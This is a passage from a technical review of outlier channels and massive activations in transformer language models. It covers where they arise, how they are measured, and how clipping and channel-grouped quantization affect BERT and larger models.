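A model can also have one kind without the other. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined three image models with the same basic design. The one trained by a method called MAE had no massive activations, but its channel 927 was large for every token. The other two, CLIP and DINOv2, had massive activations in fixed channels, but the positions of the image patches where they occurred varied from picture to picture.

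Outlier channels and massive activations are completely separate in Llama 2, but not in every model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba. Its first token has values above 1,000 in channels 1806 and 1423. Values in channel 1423 are also unusually large at most other tokens, so it is both an outlier channel and a site of massive activations.

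### Outlier channels in recent models

In *OSC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) mapped the outliers in Qwen3-8B. They called a value an outlier if it was more than five times the mean magnitude in its layer, which is about four standard deviations for a bell curve. They plotted the input to the fifteenth attention step for three prompts of 512 tokens each, with tokens as rows and channels as columns. The outliers formed vertical stripes, the pattern that outlier channels produce.

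They also measured how consistent the stripes are. They divided the channels into groups of 16, 32 or 64. For each group, they took the tokens at which it contained an outlier, found the channel that most often had the largest value, and calculated the share of those tokens at which it did. They call the average share the clustering density. If the largest value fell in a random channel, we would expect a density of little more than 3% for groups of 32 with many outliers.

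| Measured at | Clustering density |
|---|---|
| Input to attention | 60–80% |
| Input to attention's output matrix | 40–50% |
| Input to the feed-forward network | 60–70% |
| Input to the feed-forward network's last matrix | 20–35% |

These figures may be somewhat too high, because a group in which only one token has an outlier automatically scores 100% and counts as much as any other group in the average. The differences between the rows are still informative. Clustering is strongest where the network reads the normalized residual stream and weakest at the last matrix of the feed-forward network, whose input is the feed-forward network's internal units. Dettmers and colleagues left this input out because they thought it had no outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that it does, but in less predictable positions, and they report the same overall pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3 8B.

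One channel can dominate much more strongly than this. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that channel 3848 in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, is large at every position and up to five times as large as the next outlier. It stays dominant through the early and middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five largest channels are of similar size, and which one is largest changes between layers. These are measurements of the inputs to attention, which each layer scales by its own normalization gains, so the order can change even if the residual stream hardly does.

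Vemula trained small models and found that the same channel was the largest in 54% of layers at 160 million parameters and in 92% at 290 million. The fixed-dimension ratio, which compares that channel's average size with the median channel's, was 34 in the smaller model and 28 in the larger one. The outlier was therefore more consistent across layers in the larger model, but not larger relative to the median channel. Vemula also reports an excess kurtosis of 81 for the smaller model, but only the other two measurements show that the outlier is a fixed channel.

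### How common massive activations are

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey so far. The researchers ran 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 versions of models from eight families. They found at least one massive activation in 20 of the 24, though the test is lenient, since one value in one layer is enough to pass. Two of the 20 must have passed at a token other than the one with the peak value given in the paper, because that peak is below the required 1,000 times its token's median. It is 59 times the median in Gemma 2 2B and 742 times in Qwen3.5-27B.

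Of the four models that failed, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a peak of 7,968, but the other values at that token were also large, with a median of 13.9, so its ratio to the median was only about 570. The other three were Qwen3.5 models whose activations were smaller throughout, with peaks between 122 and 956.

A model's parameter count poorly predicts its largest activation. Google's Gemma 3 27B peaked at 696,320, more than ten times the largest number that the common 16-bit format float16 can hold. Qwen3-32B, which has more parameters, peaked at 35,328. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream.

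Chen and colleagues studied magnitudes and did not map channels, but their figures provide some evidence about the arrangement. In Qwen3-8B, the largest value at the layer they chose was 17,664 and the hundredth largest was 16,896, a difference of 5%. If the values were independent draws from a power law with α below 4, as Kaliaperumal assumes for BERT, the largest would typically be at least three times the hundredth. Nearly equal values are more likely if the model produces almost the same number in text after text, as Llama 2 does. Values vary more in some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, where they fell from 1,656 to 294.

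Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, tested which properties found in Llama 2 also hold in other models. They examined 18 models and found massive activations in all but one, OLMo 2 7B, when each text began with the usual start marker. As in the earlier work, the massive activations were few and occurred in very few channels.

The tokens with massive activations were less predictable. In Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models, massive activations also appeared at content words such as "polished" and "cold". In three older Gemma models, they disappeared when Owen and colleagues removed the start marker. A researcher who tests such models on text without the marker could therefore conclude that they have no massive activations.

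Two studies disagree about whether GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, has massive activations. Each attention head in these models has a learned parameter that can absorb spare attention, which makes a sink token less necessary. Qiu and colleagues found outlier channels in GPT-OSS but no massive activations, and took this as support for the idea that massive activations exist to create sinks. Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version, about 7,200 times the median of its token. Qiu and colleagues' averaging over layers can't explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues found that the values in GPT-OSS stay high over many layers. The papers may have used different model sizes or different opening tokens. Until someone repeats both measurements on the same model and texts, GPT-OSS is weak evidence either way.

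Qwen3-Next is a clearer case of outlier channels without massive activations. Qiu and colleagues report that no value in its residual stream exceeds 38.5, yet channel 1572 has larger values than all the other channels across tokens. The model's attention layers have a learned gate that can reduce their output without using an attention sink.

### How a massive activation arises

Massive activations usually appear suddenly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early steps produce them in each model they studied. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward half of the second layer produces them. In some other models, such as Gemma and Qwen3.5, Chen and colleagues saw the peak build up gradually with depth.

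Layers near the end of the network remove the large values by adding numbers of the opposite sign. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) report in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* that an early layer of Llama 2 13B puts −1,211 into channel 4743 at the first token, and that the last two layers add 415 and 824 to the same channel, a total of 1,239. In their GPT-2 model, the early value is −450 and the last two layers add 447.

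A feed-forward network can produce such numbers because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. In Llama and most recent models, the network first computes a list of internal units from the normalized input h:

unit j = SiLU(gⱼ · h) × (uⱼ · h)

Here gⱼ and uⱼ are learned weight vectors, and SiLU is the function z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The last matrix multiplies each unit's value by that unit's column of output weights and adds the results to the residual stream.

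Raman and colleagues recorded the values at each stage in the second layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The two factors multiplied in each unit never exceeded 37 in magnitude, but their product reached −499 in one unit. The next largest product was −37. The last matrix turned the −499 into large values in two channels of the residual stream, 328 and −303. The ratio between these channels is fixed because it depends only on that unit's output weights.

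Mao and colleagues asked what makes the product so large at some tokens and not at others. They gave Llama 3.2 1B random sequences of five tokens and examined the input to the feed-forward network responsible. In the sequence they describe in detail, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894, which they call the gating channel, and values below 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, and none of them developed massive activations.

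Suppose channel i of the input has a large value x. Both dot products in the formula are then approximately gⱼᵢx and uⱼᵢx. SiLU switches the unit off if gⱼᵢx is negative and lets it through if gⱼᵢx is positive, in which case the unit is approximately gⱼᵢuⱼᵢx². Doubling x therefore makes the output about four times as large, while the weights alone determine which channels it goes to. In Llama 3.2 1B, unit 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the energy in these coefficients, and its output weights are concentrated in a few channels.

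To test this, Mao and colleagues replaced the real input with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution. The network produced massive activations when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742. The input had nothing to do with language, so a large number in the right channel is enough to produce massive activations.

Researchers found a gating channel in six models. In Llama 2 7B, it is channel 310, while the massive activations appear in channels 1415 and 2533. In three of the six models, the gating channel has to be strongly negative instead of strongly positive.

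It is less clear that a large value in the gating channel is necessary. In another experiment, researchers set channel 894 of the first token to a range of values and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. Normally it received 89%. The share fell to about 46% when they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, but stayed near 89% at all values above −2.5, including those of ordinary tokens. They show massive activations at +25 and none at −25. Either the massive activations survive at ordinary values such as 0, or the sink survives without them, and we can't tell which from the attention measurements alone.

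Sun, Canziani and colleagues had given a slightly different account, also with a squared input. They assumed that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged at these tokens. The output in channel k is then approximately

λₖ (s · h)²

where s is a direction in the input and λₖ is a constant for each channel. The affected channels share nearly the same s, so they become large together. Mao and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing the numbers before and after SiLU. If SiLU left them unchanged, the cosine similarity would be 1. It was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues analyse in detail, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

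The two accounts differ less than they appear to. A low similarity can arise just because SiLU switches many units off, which Mao and colleagues' formula allows for. If the direction s lies almost along one channel, both accounts predict the same trigger. Neither explains why that channel takes on this role during training, and Mao and colleagues note that in some models several channels or units seem to share it.

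### Where outlier channels come from

Outlier channels seem to have a different origin, at least in the normalized copy. Raman and colleagues looked for them in Llama models and GPT-2. They defined an outlier channel as one whose mean exceeds the overall mean by more than four standard deviations of the whole matrix and whose own standard deviation is below one third. This definition selects nearly constant channels, so it would miss some of the channels that Dettmers and colleagues counted.

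Under this definition, outlier channels first appeared at the normalization step before the first attention layer. Raman and colleagues examined the two parts of normalization separately. Multiplying by the learned gains created new outlier channels, because a large gain enlarges the same channel for every token, while dividing each token by its overall size created none. When they replaced the gains of the affected channels with the average gain, the number of outlier channels fell.

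In the models Qiu and colleagues studied, the channels with large values in the residual stream had unusually small gains, for example 0.006 where the average gain was 1. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Raman and colleagues, who started from channels that are large after normalization. A gain of 0.006 makes a channel at 40 in the stream unremarkable, and a large gain can make a channel with ordinary values stand out. "Outlier channel" can therefore refer to different channels in the same layer, depending on whether the values are measured before or after normalization.

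Small gains also suggest a use for channels that are large in the stream. A large channel makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, but its small gain keeps its own output low. Qiu and colleagues propose that the model uses such a channel to control the size of the others. The gains are consistent with this but do not prove it.

### Kurtosis in softmax and linear attention

Most of these location studies use counts, positions or maximum values instead of kurtosis. However, Kaliaperumal reports that kurtosis in BERT rises from 9 at the embeddings to 271 at layer 11.

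To compare two kinds of attention, Dong and colleagues measured the excess kurtosis of whole matrices and of small blocks in two models. Qwen3-1.7B uses standard attention, in which a function called softmax makes the attention weights add up to one. GLA-1.3B uses a form of linear attention, which does without softmax.

The two models differed most clearly in their weights, whose excess kurtosis levelled off above 2 in the Qwen model and at about 1.1 in the GLA model. The evidence on activations is mixed. One comparison shows lower values for linear attention, but activation kurtosis was similarly erratic in both models during training, and individual blocks in the GLA model still had high kurtosis. The models differ in size and other respects, so we can't attribute the whole difference to softmax.

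Qiu and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison of 2-billion-parameter models, though they measured the largest activation rather than kurtosis. The largest activation was about 6,000 with softmax attention and 510 with linear attention. With linear attention, massive activations disappeared but outlier channels remained. The absence of massive activations could help explain a lower kurtosis over whole matrices, since a few extreme entries can dominate that figure. The remaining outlier channels would still be a problem for quantization.

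Dong and colleagues also followed the outliers through training. Between steps 400 and 5,400, large values appeared in one channel and then another. By step 15,000, they had settled in a small set of channels. The model therefore acquires the fixed positions during training, and the optimizer is one possible cause. The largest values can keep growing much later. Chen and colleagues measured four checkpoints of Ling-mini, taken after 5, 10, 15 and 20 trillion tokens, and the largest value rose from 7,648 to 10,240.

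These measurements do not show whether a model needs its large values. The large value in Llama 2 13B that varies by only 1% from text to text could be a harmless by-product of training or a constant that every later layer depends on, and the measurements would be the same in either case.

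## Quantization tests of clipping against channel-wise treatment

Quantization tests can show how outliers reduce a model's accuracy, because an engineer can change how the model stores its large values and measure the effect. The most detailed tests use BERT-base on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Guessing between the two labels is right about half the time. Bondarenko and colleagues found in 2021 that storing BERT's activations in 8 bits lowered its accuracy almost to that level, and that giving groups of channels their own scales restored it.

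In March 2026, Kaliaperumal repeated the experiment and also tested clipping, which failed. Kaliaperumal concluded that dominant channels, not rare scalar outliers, cause the collapse, and that clipping fails because those channels carry information the model needs. Other experiments support the first conclusion. The clipping test is poor evidence for the second, because the model had collapsed before any clipping.

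### Where 8-bit BERT fails

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT on eight language tasks, including QNLI, and then quantized it without further training. The table gives their QNLI results, each the median of five runs.

| Bits per weight | Bits per activation | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 91.58% |
| 8 | 32 | 91.43% |
| 32 | 8 | 52.44% |
| 8 | 8 | 52.32% |

The activations cause almost all of the loss. The last row is the setting that engineers call W8A8.

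W8A8 hurt other tasks much less. Accuracy on SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, fell only from 93.12% to 92.55%, and the score on MRPC, a paraphrase task, did not fall. Yet the paper's plots show a few channels producing outliers in BERT on every task. So outlier channels do not always ruin a quantized model, and high kurtosis would not predict which tasks will suffer.

The 52.32% was already the best result of a search over several ways to set the activation range. One method set the range to minimize the mean squared error, which usually means clipping the largest values, and it was not the best choice for activations on any of the eight tasks. This is early evidence that clipping doesn't recover BERT's performance when all channels share a scale. However, the search compared methods by their task scores, while this method minimized the error in the activations, so a clipping range chosen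 for its effect on the final answer might have done better.

Bondarenko and colleagues looked for the part of the network responsible by leaving each kind of activation unquantized in turn and quantizing all the others. They kept the weights at 32 bits throughout.

| Activations left at full precision | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.74% |
| Attention weights (softmax output) | 50.23% |
| Output of self-attention | 50.98% |
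| Sum of the embeddings | 51.22% |
| Input to softmax | 51.84% |
| Residual sum after the feed-forward network | 89.73% |
| The same sum, in layers 10 and 11 only | 88.03% |

Nearly all of the damage from quantization occurs where BERT adds the feed-forward network's output to that network's input, just before normalizing the result. Most of this damage comes from two of the model's twelve layers. The input has a small range because an earlier LayerNorm produced it, but the output has strong outliers in a few channels. A quantization scale wide enough to cover those outliers rounds away most of the detail in the other values.

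Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later confirmed this in *Outlier Suppression* by quantizing BERT at different points, taken from software that Nvidia uses to run transformers. They rounded the output of each LayerNorm but not the sum before it. With 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), and each range running from the smallest value to the largest, BERT scored 90.76% on QNLI, against 91.84% at full precision. Two W8A8 experiments can therefore differ by almost 40 points, depending on which values they round.

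### Sorting channels into groups

A separate scale for each of BERT's 768 channels would remove the problem, but the chip would then have to rescale 768 times within each sum. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a compromise, per-embedding-group quantization, in which K groups of channels each share one scale. It works as follows:

1. Run some calibration texts through the unquantized model. For each channel j, record the range rⱼ, which is its largest value minus its smallest.
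2. Sort the channels by rⱼ.
3. Cut the sorted list into K groups of equal size. With K = 3, each group has 256 channels, and the last group has those with the widest ranges.
4. Set one scale for each group from the values its channels took on the calibration texts.
5. When the model runs, multiply and add integers within each group, rescale each group's total once, and add the totals. Afterwards, put the channels back in their original order.

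The sorting happens once, before anyone uses the model. It does not change what the network computes, because the engineer can reorder the matching weights in the same way. The extra stored numbers add less than 0.04% to BERT's size.

Suppose the largest value is 60 and ordinary values stay within ±2. With one symmetric 8-bit scale, every channel has a step of about 0.47. With three sorted groups, the group with the outliers still has that step, but the other 512 channels get a step of about 0.016.

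The next table gives QNLI accuracy for different groupings. Except in the first row, the groups apply only to the feed-forward network's input, its output and their sum.

| Scales | Channel order | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for all channels | – | 51.73% |
| 3 groups | original | 80.74% |
| 6 groups | original | 89.82% |
| 3 groups | sorted by range | 91.07% |
| 6 groups | sorted by range | 91.07% |
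| 768, one per channel | – | 90.68% |

Three groups of sorted channels do as well as 768 separate scales and come within about half a point of full precision. Channel order matters a great deal with three groups but very little with six.

The widest group still contains the largest value, so its step is no finer than when all channels shared a scale. Only the values in the other 512 channels are stored more accurately, and that is enough to raise accuracy from 51.73% to 91.07%. BERT can evidently tolerate coarse rounding of the outliers, but it fails when the ordinary channels are rounded just as coarsely.

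Sorting by range would misplace a channel that stays at 60 for every token. Its range is zero, so the method would group it with the channels with the smallest values and make their shared scale too coarse. The sorted groups work well in BERT, so its outlier channels evidently vary from token to token. According to the paper, their largest values tend to occur at the separator tokens, which mark where each sentence ends.

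### Clipping and grouping in the 2026 tests

Kaliaperumal fine-tuned a BERT-base model on QNLI and tested several treatments on the 5,463 validation examples.

| Treatment | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 89.66% |
| W8A8, one scale per matrix | 54.33% |
| Some layers kept at 16 bits | 89.42% |
| Clipping at a percentile | 50.54% |
| 2 groups of channels | 49.46% |
| 3 groups of channels | 66.12% |
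| 4 groups of channels | 86.18% |

The W8A8 collapse is close to the one reported in 2021. Using 16 bits for the output matrices of attention and the feed-forward networks, and for the inputs to the residual sums, almost removes it, leaving 13 more wrong answers than at full precision. Bondarenko and colleagues had obtained a similar recovery, to 90.41%, with 36 of BERT's 161 activation quantizers at 16 bits.

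Keeping some layers in 16 bits shows where in the network precision matters, but not how the outliers are arranged, because that format has enough precision for both an isolated spike and a whole column of large values.

Percentile clipping bases the quantization step on the bulk of the activations. The step is the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values in a matrix, divided by 127. Activations with absolute values above that percentile get the highest or lowest level on the grid. Kaliaperumal also tried the 99th, 99.5th and 99.99th percentiles, and accuracy stayed at about 50.54%. Kaliaperumal interprets this as a sign that the dominant channels "encode structured signal rather than noise".

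The four thresholds clip very different numbers of entries. In a matrix with 768 channels, each channel holds 0.13% of the entries. Clipping at the 99th percentile affects 1% of the entries, equal to the number in 7.7 channels. Clipping at the 99.99th percentile affects 0.01%, equal to 8% of the number in one channel.

If one channel is large at every token, even the 99.9th percentile falls among that channel's values. The quantization step then stays coarse, and rounding removes detail from the ordinary channels. The 99th percentile would lie below the outliers as long as they fill no more than seven channels. That threshold gives a finer step but cuts off the large values in those channels. The high thresholds could therefore fail because of rounding and the low ones because of clipping, even though all four gave the same score.

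### Two scores that add up to 100

Accuracy was 50.54% with percentile clipping and 49.46% with two groups. On 5,463 examples, these correspond to 2,761 and 2,702 correct answers, which add up to 5,463. We would see this if the validation set had 2,761 examples with one label and 2,702 with the other, and the model with clipping always gave the first label while the model with two groups always gave the second.

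Results from another group, Wei and colleagues, make this explanation much more likely. They applied per-embedding-group quantization to BERT with 6-bit weights and activations, and the model scored 49.46% on QNLI. It scored the same in a 4-bit experiment that also used quantized numbers during training. A model guessing at random would get exactly 2,702 or 2,761 answers right less than 2% of the time.

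If this is right, the models clipped at different percentiles all scored the same because their output no longer depended on the text. Once a model always gives the same answer, further damage cannot lower its accuracy, so the scores cannot show whether one threshold did less harm inside the network than another. The difference between 50.54% and 49.46% doesn't measure quality either, because it depends only on which label the model always gives.

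The unclipped W8A8 model scored 54.33%, or 2,968 correct answers, only 207 more than it would get by always giving the more common label. Clipping removed this small advantage, lowering the score to 50.54%. This drop is weak evidence about what the large values do in a working model, which scores 89.66%.

A better test would clip the activations but keep everything at full precision, so that rounding could not cause any drop in accuracy. If accuracy still fell, the model would depend in some way on the size of the large values. Even then, these values might not carry information about the text, because a later layer can also depend on a constant.

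All of these results come from one training run with one random seed. With 5,463 examples, the sampling error for an accuracy near 50% is about ±1.3 points, which is small compared with the differences between two, three and four groups. A new training run could change the results by more than the sampling error, and the paper doesn't estimate how much. The 2021 medians support the collapse and the recovery with 16-bit layers, but the exact numbers need to be replicated.

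### Gathered or spread outliers

Quantization with three groups of channels scored 66.12% in the 2026 paper and 91.07% in the 2021 paper. The 2026 score is even lower than the 80.74% that Bondarenko and colleagues got without sorting the channels. The two papers describe opposite ways of sorting them, which may explain the difference.

The 2021 method puts the outlier channels together in one group. Kaliaperumal describes sorting the channels by magnitude and then distributing them across the groups, so that the outliers are not concentrated in any one group. This would defeat the purpose of grouping, because one outlier channel is enough to make its group's scale too coarse for the other channels. But Kaliaperumal also attributes the success of four groups to the dominant channels getting their own scales, which fits the 2021 order better, so it is unclear which order the experiments used.

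The accuracies fit the spread-out order surprisingly well if BERT has two dominant channels. The table shows how many of the 768 channels would be in groups without a dominant channel.

| Groups | Accuracy in 2026 | Both outliers in one group | One outlier in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.46% | 384 | 0 |
| 3 | 66.12% | 512 | 256 |
| 4 | 86.18% | 576 | 384 |

If the outliers are spread out, splitting the channels into two groups protects none of them, and the model collapses as it does with a single scale. Each additional group protects more channels. If the outliers are gathered in one group, two groups would protect half of the channels. A complete collapse is then harder to explain, especially since three groups were enough for almost full accuracy in 2021.

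The experiments also differ in other ways that could affect the results. Bondarenko and colleagues used a grid that can shift to cover a range such as −60 to 2, while the formulas in the 2026 paper use a grid symmetric around zero. If the outliers are all negative, a symmetric grid wastes almost half its levels and has steps about twice as wide. Running both orders in the same code would show how much of the 25-point gap comes from the order.

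The result for four groups is still good evidence that giving different sets of channels their own scales helps. It is weaker evidence against isolated outliers, because grouping would also limit the damage from a single spike to one group's scale. In BERT, the evidence for outlier channels comes mainly from the 2021 plots, which mark every value more than six standard deviations from the mean. Across ten texts, these values kept appearing in the same few channels.

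### Kurtosis and energy share by layer

Kaliaperumal also measured the full-precision activations on 64 validation examples. Kurtosis and the share of energy in the top 1% of channels both rose with depth. The kurtosis of a single vector is its number of channels times the sum of the channels' squared energy shares, so the top channels' combined share limits the range of possible kurtosis. The last two columns give these limits, counting the top 1% of 768 channels as eight. Kurtosis is lowest when the eight channels have equal energy and highest when one of them has nearly all of their combined energy.

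| Layer | Kurtosis | Top 1% share | Lowest possible kurtosis | Highest possible kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 9 | 15% | 3 | 16 |
| 1 | 14 | 21% | 5 | 32 |
| 2 | 41 | 29% | 9 | 62 |
| 4 | 73 | 37% | 14 | 102 |
| 10 | 135 | 49% | 23 | 181 |
| 11 | 271 | 55% | 29 | 229 |
| Pooler | 73 | 53% | 27 | 212 |

Every row except layer 11 fits within the limits. The kurtosis of 271 is not comparable with values from other papers, because the paper does not specify which numbers it was computed from.

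The other rows are informative if both figures describe one typical vector. At layer 10, for example, a kurtosis of 135 and a share of 49% would mean that the largest channel has between 41% and 42% of the energy and the remaining seven have about 8% between them. If one of those seven had most of that 8%, its values would be about ten times the size of ordinary ones, large enough to spoil the scale of a second group. So the energy figures are compatible with the two dominant channels that the grouping results suggest, but they don't prove that there are two.

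Between layer 11 and the pooler, a final layer that processes the first token's vector for the classifier, kurtosis falls from 271 to 73 but the energy share hardly changes. Kurtosis could be lower because several large channels have similar shares. Quantizing them with a shared scale would still be about as difficult, since the step size depends on the largest value and not on how many channels come close to it.

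The mean variance per channel only about doubles, from 0.25 at the embeddings to 0.58 at layer 11, while kurtosis rises much more, so the energy becomes more concentrated with depth. Kaliaperumal attributes the growth in outliers to residual connections, which keep adding each layer's output to the stream. The experiments did not test this explanation, and the paper's formula for it omits BERT's LayerNorm, which rescales every token after each addition.

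The depth pattern agrees with the 2021 finding that the residual sums in layers 10 and 11 are the hardest to quantize. But the outliers also stretch the range in those layers, so kurtosis is not needed to explain the finding. A more direct test would compare kurtosis with the accuracy lost when each layer is quantized separately.

### Clipping without rounding

Wei and colleagues tested clipping without quantization on RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design that Meta trained for longer and on more text. They clipped large activations in the feed-forward networks, just after the GELU function, and left all the numbers at full precision. Some of these activations were as large as 100. When the researchers reduced everything between 10 and 100 to 10, QNLI accuracy was 91.02%, and they reported no loss. With a lower limit, which clipped many more values, accuracy dropped suddenly to 85.93%.

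The values between 10 and 100 belonged to only about 3% of the tokens. At least in this part of the network, the largest outliers mattered less than the moderately large ones. There is some doubt about the baseline, because the paper's main results list a full-precision accuracy of 92.68% for RoBERTa on QNLI. Either this experiment used a different trained copy or the mild clipping lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

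The test clipped internal units, which matters when comparing it with Kaliaperumal's result. Zhang and colleagues, studying a much newer model, found that outliers clustered least into fixed channels in internal units. Clipping should work best on values that are large at only a few tokens, so the test does not show that an engineer could clip the outlier channels in BERT's residual sums just as safely.

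Wei and colleagues then based a method called Token-Wise Clipping on this finding. It takes the largest activation from each token and tries different percentiles of these maxima as the clipping limit. It keeps the limit that brings the quantized model's final output closest to the full-precision output, then fine-tunes the step size by gradient descent. Ordinary percentile clipping sets its limit by the share of entries to be clipped, without measuring the effect on the output, so it can clip activations that are important to the output.

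A second method, Gamma Migration, deals with channels. The researchers noticed that in BERT's LayerNorm, the learned gains γ are largest in the same channels as the outliers, so that normalization itself makes those outliers bigger. They quantize the vector before multiplying by γ and apply γ to the next layer's weights instead:

W(γ ⊙ x) = (W ⊙ γ)x

Here x is the normalized vector before scaling, and ⊙ multiplies each channel, or each column of W, by its own gain. The two sides are equal, so the unquantized model computes the same result, but x has a smaller range than γ ⊙ x. At 6 bits, the cosine similarity between the quantized and original vectors rose from 93–99%, depending on the layer, to about 99% in every layer. The weights became only slightly harder to quantize.

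The paper tested clipping and channel-wise treatment on RoBERTa, both separately and together, so the two can be compared directly. All the quantized models have 6-bit weights and activations. MNLI is a task of classifying, with three labels, whether one sentence follows from another.

| Treatment at 6 bits | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision, for comparison | 92.68% | 87.75% |
| Largest and smallest values set the range | 62.13% | 34.9% |
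| Percentile clipping, best of three thresholds | 77.16% | 72.23% |
| Gamma Migration | 78.56% | 53.53% |
| Token-Wise Clipping | 79.66% | 81.13% |
| Gamma Migration and Token-Wise Clipping | 86.82% | 83.38% |

On QNLI, clipping and channel-wise treatment help by about the same amount, and together they help more than either does alone. On MNLI, most of the improvement comes from clipping. Even ordinary percentile clipping, with thresholds of 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999%, raises QNLI accuracy by 15 points. Kaliaperumal also tried two of these thresholds. Percentile clipping therefore does not always fail, and its failure in BERT may depend on quantizing the residual sums, which Wei and colleagues did not do here.

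They did run one comparison on BERT that quantized activations at the same points as Bondarenko and colleagues, including the residual sums. At 8 bits, their combined method scored 90.02% on QNLI, not far below the 91.07% for sorted groups of channels. Gamma Migration accounts for an unknown part of this score, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. It does show that a method that includes clipping can preserve most of BERT's accuracy without separate scales for groups of channels. Kaliaperumal's conclusion that scalar clipping treats meaningful signal as noise is too broad, because its effect depends heavily on where and how an engineer clips.

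### Sixteen bits for the outlier channels

Quantizing with a separate scale for each token is the comparison that best distinguishes outlier channels from isolated outliers, but neither BERT study included it. Dettmers and colleagues tested it on the Fairseq language models, along with a method that treats outlier channels separately.

Their method, LLM.int8(), splits every matrix multiplication in two. It looks for channels with at least one activation above 6 in magnitude and multiplies those channels by their weights in 16 bits. It multiplies all the others in 8 bits and adds the two results:

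output ≈ Σ over outlier channels of (16-bit activation × 16-bit weight) + scale × Σ over other channels of (8-bit activation × 8-bit weight)

More than 99.9% of the values stay in 8 bits, so the method saves almost as much memory as full 8-bit storage. It cut memory use by a factor of 1.96 for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.

The 8-bit part uses what the paper calls vector-wise quantization, with one scale for each token's activations and one for each column of the weight matrix. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary web text. Every method except the shifted grid uses absmax quantization, in which the largest absolute value sets the scale.

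| Method | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| One scale per matrix | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| One scale per token | 14.13 | 16.49 |
| Vector-wise scales | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| One scale per matrix, with a shifted grid | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Vector-wise scales, outlier channels in 16 bits | 13.24 | 12.45 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, 8-bit storage with a single scale raises perplexity by 6.63. Giving each token its own scale removes only 2.59 of that increase, but it should have removed nearly all of it if the increase came from isolated spikes at a few tokens. Handling the outlier channels separately removes the rest, even though there are at most seven of them. We would expect this pattern from outlier channels, and it is stronger evidence for them than the recovery with grouped channels in BERT.

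The shifted grid removes more than three quarters of the damage in the larger model. It still has a single scale, but its levels run from the smallest value to the largest instead of being symmetric around zero. Most of the outlier channels in these models are always positive or always negative, so a symmetric grid leaves many levels unused on one side. Some of the harm that engineers attribute to outliers therefore comes from using a symmetric grid for values that lie mainly on one side of zero.

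Dettmers and colleagues conclude that the outlier channels need high precision because even tiny errors in them greatly affect the model. The quantization results alone don't establish this. Moving the outlier channels to 16 bits makes them more accurate, but it also gives all the other channels a finer grid, and either change could account for the recovery. In BERT, where the sorted groups separate the two effects, the finer grid for ordinary channels was enough. The same may be true of the larger models, but testing it would require giving their outlier channels a coarse 8-bit scale of their own. The paper also argues that these channels are important based on a separate experiment that sets them to zero.

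Outliers do more damage in 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 levels, and recent methods still treat them by channel. (An alternative is to rotate the activations, which spreads each large channel over all the others.) Zhang and colleagues quantized Qwen3 models to 4 bits with one scale for each small group of neighbouring channels, for example 32. Ahead of time, their method finds the channel in each group that most often has the largest outlier and stores its position in a table. When the model runs, the method sets this channel to zero in the 4-bit copy, so that the other channels in the group get a finer scale, and multiplies the removed channel separately in 16 bits.

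Average accuracy over several benchmarks fell by 2.19 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.12 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The fixed positions also save time because the chip does not have to search for outliers in every text, and the matrix multiplications ran up to 1.78 times as fast as 8-bit ones. For the last matrix of each feed-forward network, Zhang and colleagues used 8-bit floating-point numbers instead, because the position of the largest value changes too much from token to token for a fixed table to be useful.

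## What happens when outliers are deleted or held constant

Researchers have also altered the large values in unquantized models, where rounding plays no part. Setting outlier channels to zero usually damages the model severely. Setting massive activations to zero ruins some models and hardly affects others. But when researchers replace each massive activation with its average over many texts, the models work as well as before.

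Setting a value to zero tests whether the model gets worse without it. Holding the value at its average keeps its size but removes its variation between texts, so this tests whether the value carries information about the text that later layers use.

### Deleting channels from BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that BERT-base depends heavily on two of its 768 channels. They looked for outliers in the weights instead of the activations. Each of the model's twelve layers ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned gain and constant for each channel. The researchers selected channels where both values were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, and only channels 308 and 381 qualified. They then set both values to zero for these channels in every layer, which makes the channels zero in every layer's output. This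 changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

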